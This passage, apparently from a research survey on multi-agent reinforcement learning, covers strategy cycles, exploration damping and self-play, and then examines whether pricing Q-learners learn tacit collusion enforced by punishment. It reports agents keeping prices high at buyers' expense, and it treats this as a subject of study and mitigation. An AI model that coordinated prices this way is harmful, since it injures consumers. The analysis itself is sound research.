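dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

Suppose the matcher starts at 80% heads and the other player at 50%. Heads now earns the other player an average of −0.6 and tails earns 0.6, so that player moves toward tails. The matcher then has a reason to move toward tails as well, and so on around the loop:

| Point in the loop | Matcher's chance of heads | Other player's chance of heads | Next shift |
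|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | Other player toward tails |
| One quarter | 50% | 20% | Matcher toward tails |
| Halfway | 20% | 50% | Other player toward heads |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% | Matcher toward heads |
| End | 80% | 50% | The loop repeats |

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays at 0.04 throughout, so the players neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it. The matcher loses up to 0.2 points a round in the first quarter, wins up to 0.2 in the second, and the advantage keeps switching between the players. Each player is only moving toward whichever action currently has the higher payoff, but a chart of the payoffs would look like a series of attacks and counterattacks. Over a full loop, both players break even.

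Real learners update in steps, so they overshoot a little. With steps of 0.1 in the equations above, a small loop around the equilibrium grows about 37% wider each time around. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) measured the effect in matching pennies using exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to the best reply. With payoffs of 1 and −1, exploitability cannot exceed 2. After 5,000 steps of plain self-play it was 1.998, meaning the players had become almost completely predictable. An "optimistic" version of the learning rule, which uses the last change in payoffs to predict the next, reduced exploitability to zero to four decimal places. The cycle therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

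The average of the policies can look settled while the policies themselves keep changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with regret matching, a rule that favors actions in proportion to how much more they would have earned so far. After 20,000 rounds of self-play in a three-action game, the average strategy was 33.4%, 32.9% and 33.7%, very close to equilibrium, but the current strategy was still cycling. The average is the better estimate of the equilibrium, but a researcher who wants to show what the agents are doing to each other now has to report the current policy.

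### A population that cycles through strategies

Populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma can also cycle. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, modeled finite populations of players who always defect, always cooperate or play tit-for-tat. Successful strategies spread, and mutation occasionally introduces a different one. The population moves from defectors to tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators, then back to defectors. This happens even though always defecting is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that a lone player would do worse by abandoning while everyone else kept to it.

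Ten-round games with the standard payoffs show why each group is vulnerable to the next. The table gives the total score of the strategy on the left.

| | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9 to their 10. But once tit-for-tat players make up more than one seventeenth of the population (about 6%), they do better than defectors because they earn 30 points from each other. In a small population, chance can raise their share above this threshold. After the defectors have gone, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation score the same, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. When unconditional cooperators exceed 44% of the population, a new defector scores more than the 30 points the other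 players earn, and defection takes over.

Cooperation collapses in this last step because the unconditional cooperators never retaliate against defectors, though an observer who tracked only the overall cooperation rate might mistake the collapse for a breakdown of trust. Mutation plays the same role here as exploration does for a learning agent. It keeps the cycle going, because without it a population of defectors would keep defecting.

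### How exploration damps a policy cycle

In matching pennies, by contrast, exploration can stop the cycle. The effect is easiest to see by tracking a player's log-odds of choosing heads, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is zero at 50% and grows as the player comes to favor heads. With Boltzmann exploration at temperature τ, the equation becomes

dz/dt = (payoff advantage of heads) − τz

Without exploration, every past advantage of heads remains in z until an opposite advantage cancels it, so the players repeatedly overshoot the equilibrium. The exploration term makes old preferences fade unless current payoffs keep supporting them. If both players explore at τ = 0.1, a small loop shrinks by about 47% each time around. If only one does, the loop still shrinks by about 27%, because the other player is reacting to an opponent whose swings are getting smaller.

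Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied a lopsided version of matching pennies in which, at equilibrium, one player chooses heads a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. Without exploration, the players circled this equilibrium, but exploration by just one player made both converge. They also proved that if all agents explore, even slightly, play converges to a single outcome in any network of zero-sum games.

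A larger network can need more than one explorer. In a chain of seven agents, each trying to match one neighbor and mismatch the other, Leonardos and colleagues let only the first three explore. Over 100 runs, the final policies of agents 4 and 6 varied. When all seven explored, every run reached the same outcome.

Outside zero-sum games, a little exploration may not be enough to make play converge. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that play converges in any game if every agent's temperature is above δ(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and δ is the most that one other agent can change the reward of any action by switching its own. In the standard prisoner's dilemma δ is 4, so two agents are certain to converge at temperatures above 4. With ten agents and the same δ, the guarantee requires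 temperatures above 36. This condition is sufficient, but many games converge at far lower temperatures. Temperatures high enough to guarantee convergence can also make choices close to random. In the prisoner's dilemma at a temperature of 4, two memoryless agents that ignore the future cooperate about 41% of the time.

The number of agents matters less if each one interacts with only a few others. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, simulated 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors. A temperature of about 0.3 was enough for learning to converge when each agent had two neighbors in a ring, but agents that all played each other needed a much higher temperature. They also warn that slow convergence can look like non-convergence, even after the 75,000 steps they used in their tests on random games.

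All of these results come from models in which an agent updates its estimates for every action at the same rate. Ordinary Q-learners do not, and memoryless Boltzmann learners in the prisoner's dilemma can cycle at a temperature of 1 because their estimates are outdated. The proofs therefore do not cover such cycles. Convergence can also lower payoffs. Hussain and colleagues give conditions under which agents that never settle earn more than they would at the equilibrium, and in their experiments payoffs fell as exploration pushed the agents toward it. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) proved in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that a period of exploration can leave agents better or worse off by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

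### Recovering cooperation after a collapse

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the agents' actions also change their environment. The agents learn values quickly and adjust their policies slowly, so the values stay up to date. They receive a bonus for keeping their policies random, and the weight on this bonus works like a temperature.

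One of the games is a two-state version of matching pennies in which the players swap the roles of matcher and mismatcher whenever agent 1 chooses heads. Without exploration, agents that care only about the next payoff trace closed loops. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 behave chaotically, and policies that start 0.001 apart follow quite different paths. Geng and colleagues measured this with the maximum Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which a tiny difference between two starting points grows. Without exploration, the exponent was close to zero for most discount factors and became positive at high ones. With an exploration weight of 0.1, it was negative at every discount factor, so small differences died out. Ten runs from different starting points all converged to 50% heads.

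Their second game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 5. If anyone defects, the environment degrades and both players earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. At a discount factor of 0.9, mutual cooperation can sustain itself, but so can mutual defection. What happens to a pair that starts out mostly defecting depends on how much the agents explore:

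| Exploration weight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperation from about half of the starting policies, mostly defection from the rest |
| 1.5 | Cooperation from every starting policy that uses both actions |
| 5.5 | Neither action clearly wins out |

The equilibria of their equations explain the pattern. At a weight of 0.5, agents in the defection trap cooperate in only about 13% of rounds spent in the good environment, too rarely for either to gain much from the other's cooperation. At 1.5, preferences for defection fade faster, the agents cooperate more often, and the good environment lasts long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. At 5.5, preferences for cooperation fade just as readily, and both agents cooperate about half the time.

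Exploration can help agents recover from a collapse, but only in a game that already rewards cooperation. Here, the degrading environment provides that reward. Memoryless agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma have no incentive to cooperate, and more exploration would only make their actions more random.

### Drivers who rediscover a shortcut

Cycles take a different form under ε-greedy learning. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 memoryless Q-learners repeatedly choosing among three routes, up, down and cross. If half take up and half take down, every trip takes 1.5 time units. A driver who switches alone to cross takes only about 1, so cross attracts more drivers. If k is the share of drivers on cross and the others split evenly, cross takes 1 + k and the other routes take 1.5 + k/2. Cross stays faster until everyone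 is on it, when every trip takes 2.

The learners did not stay there. Travel times rose gradually as drivers moved to cross, then dropped suddenly as many left it, and the process began again. Out-of-date estimates are again the likely reason. Drivers on cross still value the other routes as they were when traffic was lighter, so once the travel time on cross nears 2, those routes look attractive to many drivers at about the same time. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to such delays. When they let drivers update their estimates for all three routes equally fast, the cycles disappeared.

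Carissimo and colleagues ran these simulations at ε = 0.01, because earlier work had found the best coordination there, and varied the learning rate instead. A learning rate of 0.7 gave short cycles with sharp drops, and a rate of 0.01 gave long, flat ones. At the lowest learning rates, their automatic cycle count failed and gave periods that were too short. There is less evidence on exploration itself. Average travel costs were lowest at small values of ε. At high values, the researchers describe the system as very noisy but changing little over time. More exploration therefore seems to weaken the cycle but make the average trip slower.

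The drivers' interests also conflict over how much to explore. When everyone else explores little, a driver who explores more notices sooner that the cross route has become fast again. If each designer tuned their own agent, they would therefore move away from the settings that produce the cycles with the shortest travel times.

### Why the same exploration can start one cycle and stop another

Exploration can calm these cycles, and one exploratory defection can also set off a long echo. These results are compatible because the calculations hold different things fixed. In an echo, the policies do not change, so exploration only adds random moves, and tit-for-tat players copy each one. The models of damping average out the random moves, leaving a steady pull on both policies toward randomness that keeps either from swinging too far.

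Both effects can occur when agents remember the last round and are still learning. Raising the temperature causes more accidental defections for the agents to retaliate against, but may also stop their policies from cycling. Lowering it makes retaliation echoes rarer but can let a policy cycle grow. A drop in conflict after a change in the exploration rate therefore doesn't by itself show which kind of cycle caused the conflict.

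The type of exploration matters too. An ε-greedy agent sometimes acts at random, without directly changing its preferences. These random actions can still dampen a cycle by keeping its estimates of rarely used actions up to date, or strengthen one by repeatedly exposing it to the reward for defecting against a cooperator.

### Deep self-play

The learners discussed so far keep a few numbers each, but large neural networks can cycle too. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), policy-gradient methods in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how this can happen in practice. An agent that trains only against its current self may forget how to beat its earlier versions, so a strategy it once defeated can become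 effective again.

Savcı tested this in four board games. After each training run, Savcı froze the policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. A high win rate for the new opponent means the policy has weaknesses that self-play did not remove. The table compares plain self-play with two methods that pull the policy toward a reference, which is either a fixed policy or a running average of the agent's own past policies.

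| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 92% |

Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, is the exception. Plain self-play improved steadily, and the new opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 35% to 28% over training. The plain policy also beat the running-average policy head to head, 59% to 40%. Savcı concludes that pulling the policy toward a moving reference helps only where plain self-play cycles.

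That conclusion goes a little beyond the board-game data. Savcı directly observed policies cycling in the matrix games and reports oscillation in the Coin Game, where players compete to collect coins. In Connect Four and Othello, the evidence is that the plain policy remained easy to beat. A cycling policy would be easy to beat, but so would one that had stopped improving, which is how Savcı explains the results in Hex. Playing saved versions of the policy against one another would test for cycles more directly, since a real cycle should contain versions A, B and C such that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

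A bonus for randomness is mathematically the same as a pull toward a fixed reference policy that chooses every action equally often, so results for fixed references bear on exploration. In these games, a constant pull toward a fixed policy barely helped where plain self-play did badly, and did great harm in Animal Shogi. The damping that works in matching pennies may not carry over to large games, at least at the settings Savcı tried.

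### Training language models together

Self-play with language models usually means training one model in both roles. In the setup described in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), the prompt specifies which player the model is, and every update changes both players at once. The training signal is noisy because the opponent keeps improving. Some games also favor one role, so the method compares each result with the average for the same role. Otherwise, the model would be rewarded or penalized partly for the role it played.

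In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. They tried to prevent cycles by requiring each new program to defeat all of its predecessors together, so it could not succeed by beating the latest one while losing to an older one. A program evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. Over more rounds against the growing set of opponents, the programs became more general and separate runs converged on similar behavior, which is the opposite of what an endless cycle of counters would produce. However, the learning took place in the programs, and the language model's weights did not change.

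Training can also cycle without an opponent. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports a repeating pattern in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. As a model settles on successful behavior, its attempts become more alike, which sets off a sudden rise in randomness. The attempts then become more varied, which allows training to settle again and restores the original conditions. In one case, a small Llama model learning to use a simulated shopping site went through this rise in randomness, and its reward then fell to zero.

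Two models trained together in a prisoner's dilemma could go through the same swings, and their defection rates would probably rise and fall accordingly. If both roles share one set of weights, both sides would start defecting more at the same time. Training the same model against a fixed partner would help separate the explanations, since any swings that continued could not be a response to a changing opponent.

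## Price wars between learning agents and whether they are punishment

Researchers have studied apparent retaliation between learning agents most closely in simulated markets. Two programs set prices for competing firms, and each learns from its own profits. They often settle on prices well above the competitive level. If an experimenter then makes one cut its price for a single round, the other usually cuts too, and after a few rounds of low prices both raise their prices again. Economists disagree about whether the other program's cut is a punishment, and whether the prospect of it keeps prices high.

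In these markets, sellers cooperate with each other by charging a high price, at the buyers' expense. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduce the standard simulated market to two prices. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could raise its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price of 1.93 maximizes the firms' joint profit. Each firm earns 0.338 a round if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.368 and leaves the other with 0.118. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting is defection. By the market's demand formula, buyers pay 31% more per unit and buy 23% less at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, so they benefit from a price war between the sellers.

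### The forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started the debate with simulations in which two Q-learners choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, with a unit cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each agent's state is the last pair of prices, so each agent has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The agents begin by pricing at random, and exploration then fades toward zero. A session ends when neither agent's greedy action has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, which typically takes several hundred thousand rounds or more.

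In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the agents earned 85% of the extra profit that separates monopoly from competition. Part of this comes from the fact that most of the 15 prices they could choose from are above the competitive level. By den Boer and colleagues' figures, two firms choosing among those prices at random would each earn 0.280 a round, which is halfway between competitive and monopoly profit.

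Calvano and colleagues then ran a forced-deviation test. For one round, they made one agent charge whatever price would earn it the most that round, given its rival's current price, and then watched how both agents behaved. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their earlier levels within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the agent that made it, typically by 3–4%. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to collude and to enforce collusion by punishing defectors for a limited time. They never saw grim trigger, in which one defection is punished forever, and they attribute its absence to exploration.

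Calvano and colleagues had other reasons to interpret the price wars as punishment. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. Agents that gave little weight to future profits, for which punishment hardly matters, did the same, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the gain in profit fell from 85% to 16%. When the forced cut was small, both agents priced below it in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would overshoot like this, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not.

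### Tests for genuine collusion

"Algorithmic collusion" covers at least three related phenomena, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026). This section concerns tacit collusion through reward and punishment, which Calvano and colleagues call genuine. Their 2023 paper sets out how to tell it from spurious collusion. If punishment sustains the high prices, those prices should disappear when agents have no memory or are too impatient to care about punishment. A forced price cut should also provoke a response.

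These criteria were applied to a market with two identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2. What the agents learned depended on how they explored. Agents that explored at random met the criteria. Without memory, they nearly always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available above cost. With a one-round memory, they priced competitively when impatient and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when patient, and they responded to forced price cuts.

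Other agents explored without randomness by starting with very high estimates of what every price would earn. Each price they tried earned less than its estimate, so they moved on to the next. Their collusion was spurious, because they got stuck at high prices even with no memory or almost no weight on future profits, and forced price cuts did not provoke punishment.

These criteria are good at excluding causes that don't require memory, but less good at excluding causes that require memory and involve no threat. For example, two policies might happen to lead back to the same pair of prices from almost any starting point. This requires memory, and it would also produce a price cut, a response and a return to the earlier prices.

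### Price wars without a threat

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, like price cuts, set off price wars. This is odd for a cartel, since a firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from them. Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion is genuine, because even grim trigger punishes a rise as well as a cut. They admit it is puzzling that agents learn to do this by trial and error.

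Den Boer and colleagues object that a price cut, a response and a return to the earlier price do not show that the policies form an equilibrium. They prove this with a two-price example in which both firms price low after a round in which firm A undercut firm B, and price high in every other situation.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | High | Low (forced) | Low | High |
| Firm B | High | High | Low | High |

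Firm A loses from its forced cut as long as its discount factor is above about 0.27, so the example has every feature that Calvano and colleagues took as evidence of punishment. B's low price in round 2 is retaliation, since B would have priced high if A had. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. B's own high price therefore doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation. In this example, forcing a cut by B as well would have shown that A doesn't retaliate.

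Such pairs are common among trained agents, at least with two prices. In 1,000 runs by den Boer and colleagues, 41% ended with both agents playing Pavlov and 2.4% with both playing grim trigger, the only two equilibria that involve punishment. Another 3.6% ended in permanent defection, and the remaining 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. Pairs in a punishing equilibrium can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so at least two fifths of the cooperation came from pairs that were not in one.

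Banchio and Mantegazza describe a mechanism that involves no punishment, in which memoryless learners spontaneously become coupled through correlated errors in their estimates. They prove that this coupling can keep prices high in a simulated market and can lead bidders in keyword auctions to divide the keywords among themselves. The coupling does not directly explain the 2020 results, because the memoryless agents there priced almost competitively. This is probably because the coupling requires limited exploration, and the 2020 agents explored heavily before they settled.

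Even when learners are memoryless, though, exploiting a rival can reduce a firm's own profit. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies firms that choose how much their memoryless Q-learners explore. Raising the exploration rate lets a firm's agent defect more often while its rival is still cooperating. But a learner that is exploited for long enough will settle on defection itself, which Conjeaud compares to the discipline of tit-for-tat. Both firms end up earning more than under competition, though they explore more than is good for them jointly. If this counts as punishment, it results from learning and would vanish if the experimenter froze the agents' Q-values.

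### Why two frozen policies must end in a cycle

The return to high prices is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for punishment because of how frozen policies behave, although it looks like the most deliberate part of the pattern.

A frozen policy that always picks its greedy action gives exactly one price for each state. If the state is the last pair of prices, then today's pair determines tomorrow's. With 15 prices each, there are 225 possible pairs, so some pair must occur twice in any 226 consecutive rounds. Whatever followed it the first time will follow it again, and play repeats from then on. The repeating part may be a single pair of prices or a longer loop. A longer memory adds states, but the argument still holds as long as their number is finite.

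An attractor is a state or loop where play can settle in this way, and its basin is the set of states that lead to it. A disturbed pair is certain to return to its original attractor only if there are no others. The table applies this to pairs that remember one round and choose between cooperating and defecting.

| Frozen policies | Where play can settle | After one forced defection from mutual cooperation |
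|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | Mutual cooperation, alternating defections or mutual defection | Alternating defections for good |
| Grim trigger and grim trigger | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection | Mutual defection for good |
| Pavlov and Pavlov | Mutual cooperation only | Cooperation again after two rounds |
| Firms A and B above | Mutual cooperation only | Cooperation again after one or two rounds |

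When there is only one attractor, play returns to it after every disturbance, whatever the cause. Both pairs in the last two rows have a single attractor that draws in every state, but two Pavlov players are in equilibrium in the two-price market if their discount factor is above 0.27, while firms A and B are not in equilibrium. A return can therefore happen with or without real punishment.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

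Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, applied this argument and most of the earlier objections to the 15-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million rounds each, then ran every test with learning and exploration switched off. They measured prices with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

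Their pairs averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78. If both firms charged that price, they would capture about 86% of the extra profit, so the agents were as collusive as those in the 2020 study. They also reacted to a forced price cut in the same way. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and in 1,006 pairs (98%) prices returned to their previous level, after an average of 4.7 rounds.

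The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices recovered as before. This result, from a large set of frozen policies, confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding.

Next, they followed play from all 225 states of each pair to see where it ended up. In 914 pairs (89%), every state led to the same attractor. To find out how much of this was due to training, they built 1,024 pairs of agents with random Q-values.

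| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Agents with random policies, which have learned nothing, still return to the attractor in seven trials out of ten. A return is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with trained agents as with random ones. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and it raises the price at the attractor.

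Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this the pivotal result. It is decisive for the return but explains less about the price cut, because a single attractor determines where play ends, not the path it takes. The low prices along that path make undercutting costly. They conclude that the response to a cut and the response to a rise "cannot differ", but this holds only for where play ends.

The agents may price low after almost any disturbance because that is their default in unfamiliar states, and some published numbers support this explanation. In the 2020 study, rivals responded to a forced cut by dropping their price to an average of about 1.5 to 1.6 in nearly every case, regardless of the size of the cut and whether prices had started at 1.66 or 1.93. Calvano and colleagues started each agent's Q-table with the values it would have against a rival that prices at random. Den Boer and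 colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is 1.58, so an agent that had learned nothing would charge 1.58 in every state.

The 2020 agents had learned something, because exploration alone updated each Q-value about 20 times on average, leaving the starting value with only 3% of the weight. But most of those updates must have come early, when the rival was still pricing mostly at random, and the agent would have learned roughly the same price from them.

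If this is right, it also answers the argument about overshooting. A lookup table's entries for nearby states need not be similar, so a small deviation can move a pair of agents to a state where both price far lower. The 2020 study also found that punishment was harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76, and presented this as further evidence of real collusion. The correlation may be partly arithmetic, since the fall to about 1.55 is larger from a higher starting price.

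Another result from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports the same conclusion. They retrained the agents on finer price grids without increasing the number of training rounds, and the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They interpret this as weaker coordination, because the agents spread the same experience over more states. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, and on the two finest grids there was almost no variation between pairs. Assuming the agents had the same starting values as in 2020, they probably never moved away from those values. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, four times the number of training rounds. Prices on those grids were above the competitive level, but little of that came from what the agents had learned from each other.

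A default response can still deter undercutting. An agent that undercuts ends up in a state where its rival prices low, and that low price loses it money whether the rival learned the response or started with it. The leftover punishment rule in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues works the same way.

### Agents meeting punishers and strangers

If the agents had learned to punish, one might expect them to avoid provoking a rival that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 agents with a grim-trigger program, starting from the cooperative price so that nothing had yet triggered punishment. Within four rounds, 1,577 agents (77%) had undercut the program and set off permanent punishment, and they never went back to cooperating.

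This shows that the agents have no general rule for dealing with punishers. It is weaker evidence about how they behave in the setting where they trained. Each agent had learned to cooperate at one particular pair of prices, so most of them probably started in an unfamiliar state, where they usually choose a low price. A frozen agent also can't learn from the punishment that follows. The agents did no better against nine scripted opponents. Their average index was 0.16, ranging from 0.12 against a program that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

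The researchers also looked at how each agent's price depends on its rival's last price. In a single round of this market, the most profitable response to a higher rival price is a higher price. The learned responses followed that pattern only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.18 and a range of −0.70 to 0.84 across individual agents. This is not conclusive either, because a punishing rule doesn't have to resemble the best response in a single round.

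The researchers wrote two punishing rules by hand to test whether a table of this size could hold a clear one. Under the first, an agent charged the competitive price for as long as its rival kept undercutting, then stopped punishing it. Under the second, the agent never stopped. Both rules worked as intended, so the format of the policies was not the obstacle to clear punishment.

Another way to separate what an agent has learned from what a pair has learned is a stranger rematch, in which the experimenter pairs agents from separate training runs and leaves learning off. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) did this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, using a version of the market with 20 prices. Collusion broke down, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a policy fits its training partner so closely that it fails with other agents.

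Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The drop therefore came from losing a partner whose off-path responses led back to the settled price, not simply from disagreement about which price to charge.

The 2020 study had already matched trained agents with new partners, but it let them keep learning. The profit gain first dropped from 85% to about 20%. This fits the later result, because an index of 0.134 corresponds to roughly 22% if both firms charge the same price. The agents then learned to cooperate with their new partners in less than a tenth of the original training time, though at a somewhat lower level.

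Rematched agents also price well below the random benchmark, which is an index of 0.50 for two firms choosing at random among the 15 prices. Frozen policies therefore lean toward low prices outside their own pair rather than becoming random, as one would expect if low prices are either a punishment for anything unfamiliar or a default.

In some market settings, Eschenbaum and colleagues could keep prices high when agents were matched with new rivals by letting each agent remember only its own last price. Such an agent can't react to a rival's price cut, so retaliation can't be what sustains its high prices. Other kinds of punishment could still be involved. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns regulators against only checking whether an algorithm conditions on competitors' past prices, because algorithms can learn to punish themselves.

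### Whether undercutting pays

For economists, the decisive question is whether an agent could do better by abandoning the high price. The two sides report seemingly contradictory results on this question.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with the 2020 study on the deviation it tested. They found that a one-round price cut loses money in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92%). The cutter gains 0.035 in the round of the cut and loses 0.208 over the following rounds, a net loss of roughly half a round's profit.

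However, a one-round price cut is a poor way to exploit a rival. After the cut, the agent returns to its own policy, which often prescribes a low price too. Calvano and colleagues remark that it is tempting to describe the cutter as taking part in its own punishment. An agent trying to make money would not have to take part. It could keep its price low, try a different one, or steer play toward states where its rival's table happens to prescribe a high price.

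Once the rival is frozen, it becomes a predictable environment with 225 states, so the best such plan can be calculated exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 agents. The best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's own policy on average, and almost 94% more in the most extreme case. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

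The 2020 study reported that both agents played best responses in about half of its sessions, at least in the states they visited, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. It concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms, no matter how smart the opponent". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible because, as they read it, the earlier calculation covered only gains from changing one move and then returning to the policy, while theirs allows any sequence of moves. If they are right, the 2020 conclusion about smart opponents was too strong.

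Differences in training account for some of the gap. The main 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed number of rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When the researchers trained five more pairs under the 2020 stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%, and a one-round price cut lost money in all five. The direction of the result probably holds, but five pairs are too few to estimate its size reliably.

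The agents forgo a lot of profit because, as exploration fades, they visit only a narrow band of states around their usual prices and have almost no chance of finding a profitable sequence of several moves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for situations that occur but untested for any others. An agent may therefore be badly wrong about its own future profits without misjudging its rival's intentions.

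### The case for calling it punishment

Several of the objections are weaker than they seem. Punishment does not have to be selective. In the theory of repeated games, a rule can respond to every departure from the agreed path, including a generous one, and in Green and Porter's model firms fight price wars that no firm provoked. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this, and also that retaliation may discourage simple price cuts.

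Skeptics have a harder time explaining why agents that care about the future settle on high prices and impatient ones do not, if low prices after a disturbance are only a default with no influence on behavior. The natural explanation is that patient agents tried undercutting while exploring, ran into low prices afterward and learned that undercutting was unprofitable. If so, the low prices do deter deviations, but only those that an agent is likely to try by chance.

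Researchers have also found evidence of learned punishment in simpler markets, where they can read the strategies directly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners in a stylized market learn to punish price deviations, and that the most successful ones learn Pavlov. This agrees with the two-price runs of den Boer and colleagues, in which Pavlov was the most common equilibrium. Learned punishment may be easier to find with a small Q-table because agents visit every state often enough to learn a sensible response.

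*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) goes furthest in treating the learned policies as punishment. It models the policies as simple penal codes, a concept from the economist Dilip Abreu. Such a code consists of an agreed path of play and a punishment path for each player. Anyone who deviates, even from a punishment, triggers their own punishment path, and following the code must be in every player's interest at every point.

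They then try to remove the punishment. During training, each agent pays a penalty proportional to how differently it acts after its rival prices low and after its rival prices high. This difference is 0 if the agent acts the same way in both cases and 1 if its actions in the two cases never overlap. The agents also receive invented experiences in which undercutting goes unpunished. When the penalty and the invented experiences were both strong enough, a profit-based collusion index fell from 0.88 to 0.003. In a test of agents trained with the penalty alone, one agent was forced to cut its price, and its rival no longer reacted.

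Unlike the other studies, this experiment intervenes on the response itself, and its results suggest that the response helps keep prices high. They do not show that the response is a threat, because the penalty applies to any dependence on the rival's last price, including the kind that leads a pair back to its usual prices after a disturbance. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partially. The invented experiences alone had little effect, which is some evidence against the idea that prices stay high only because the agents never discover that undercutting is profitable.

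Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that treating the policies as penal codes is a modeling assumption, based on the 2020 results. Those results fit the assumption poorly, so "penal code" is at best an approximate description of these policies. A penal code requires each player to act in its own interest in every state, and the 2020 study found that agents very rarely did so outside the states they normally visit. The 17.5% gain from the best deviation suggests that they often fail to do so even in their usual states.

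Most of this evidence comes from agents that use small lookup tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested one learning algorithm with one demand formula, one discount factor and a memory of one round, and most of their results concern a single grid of 15 prices. The argument that play must end in a cycle also requires deterministic policies and a finite number of states. It does not apply in the same form to agents that randomize or keep learning, or to neural networks with continuous inputs.

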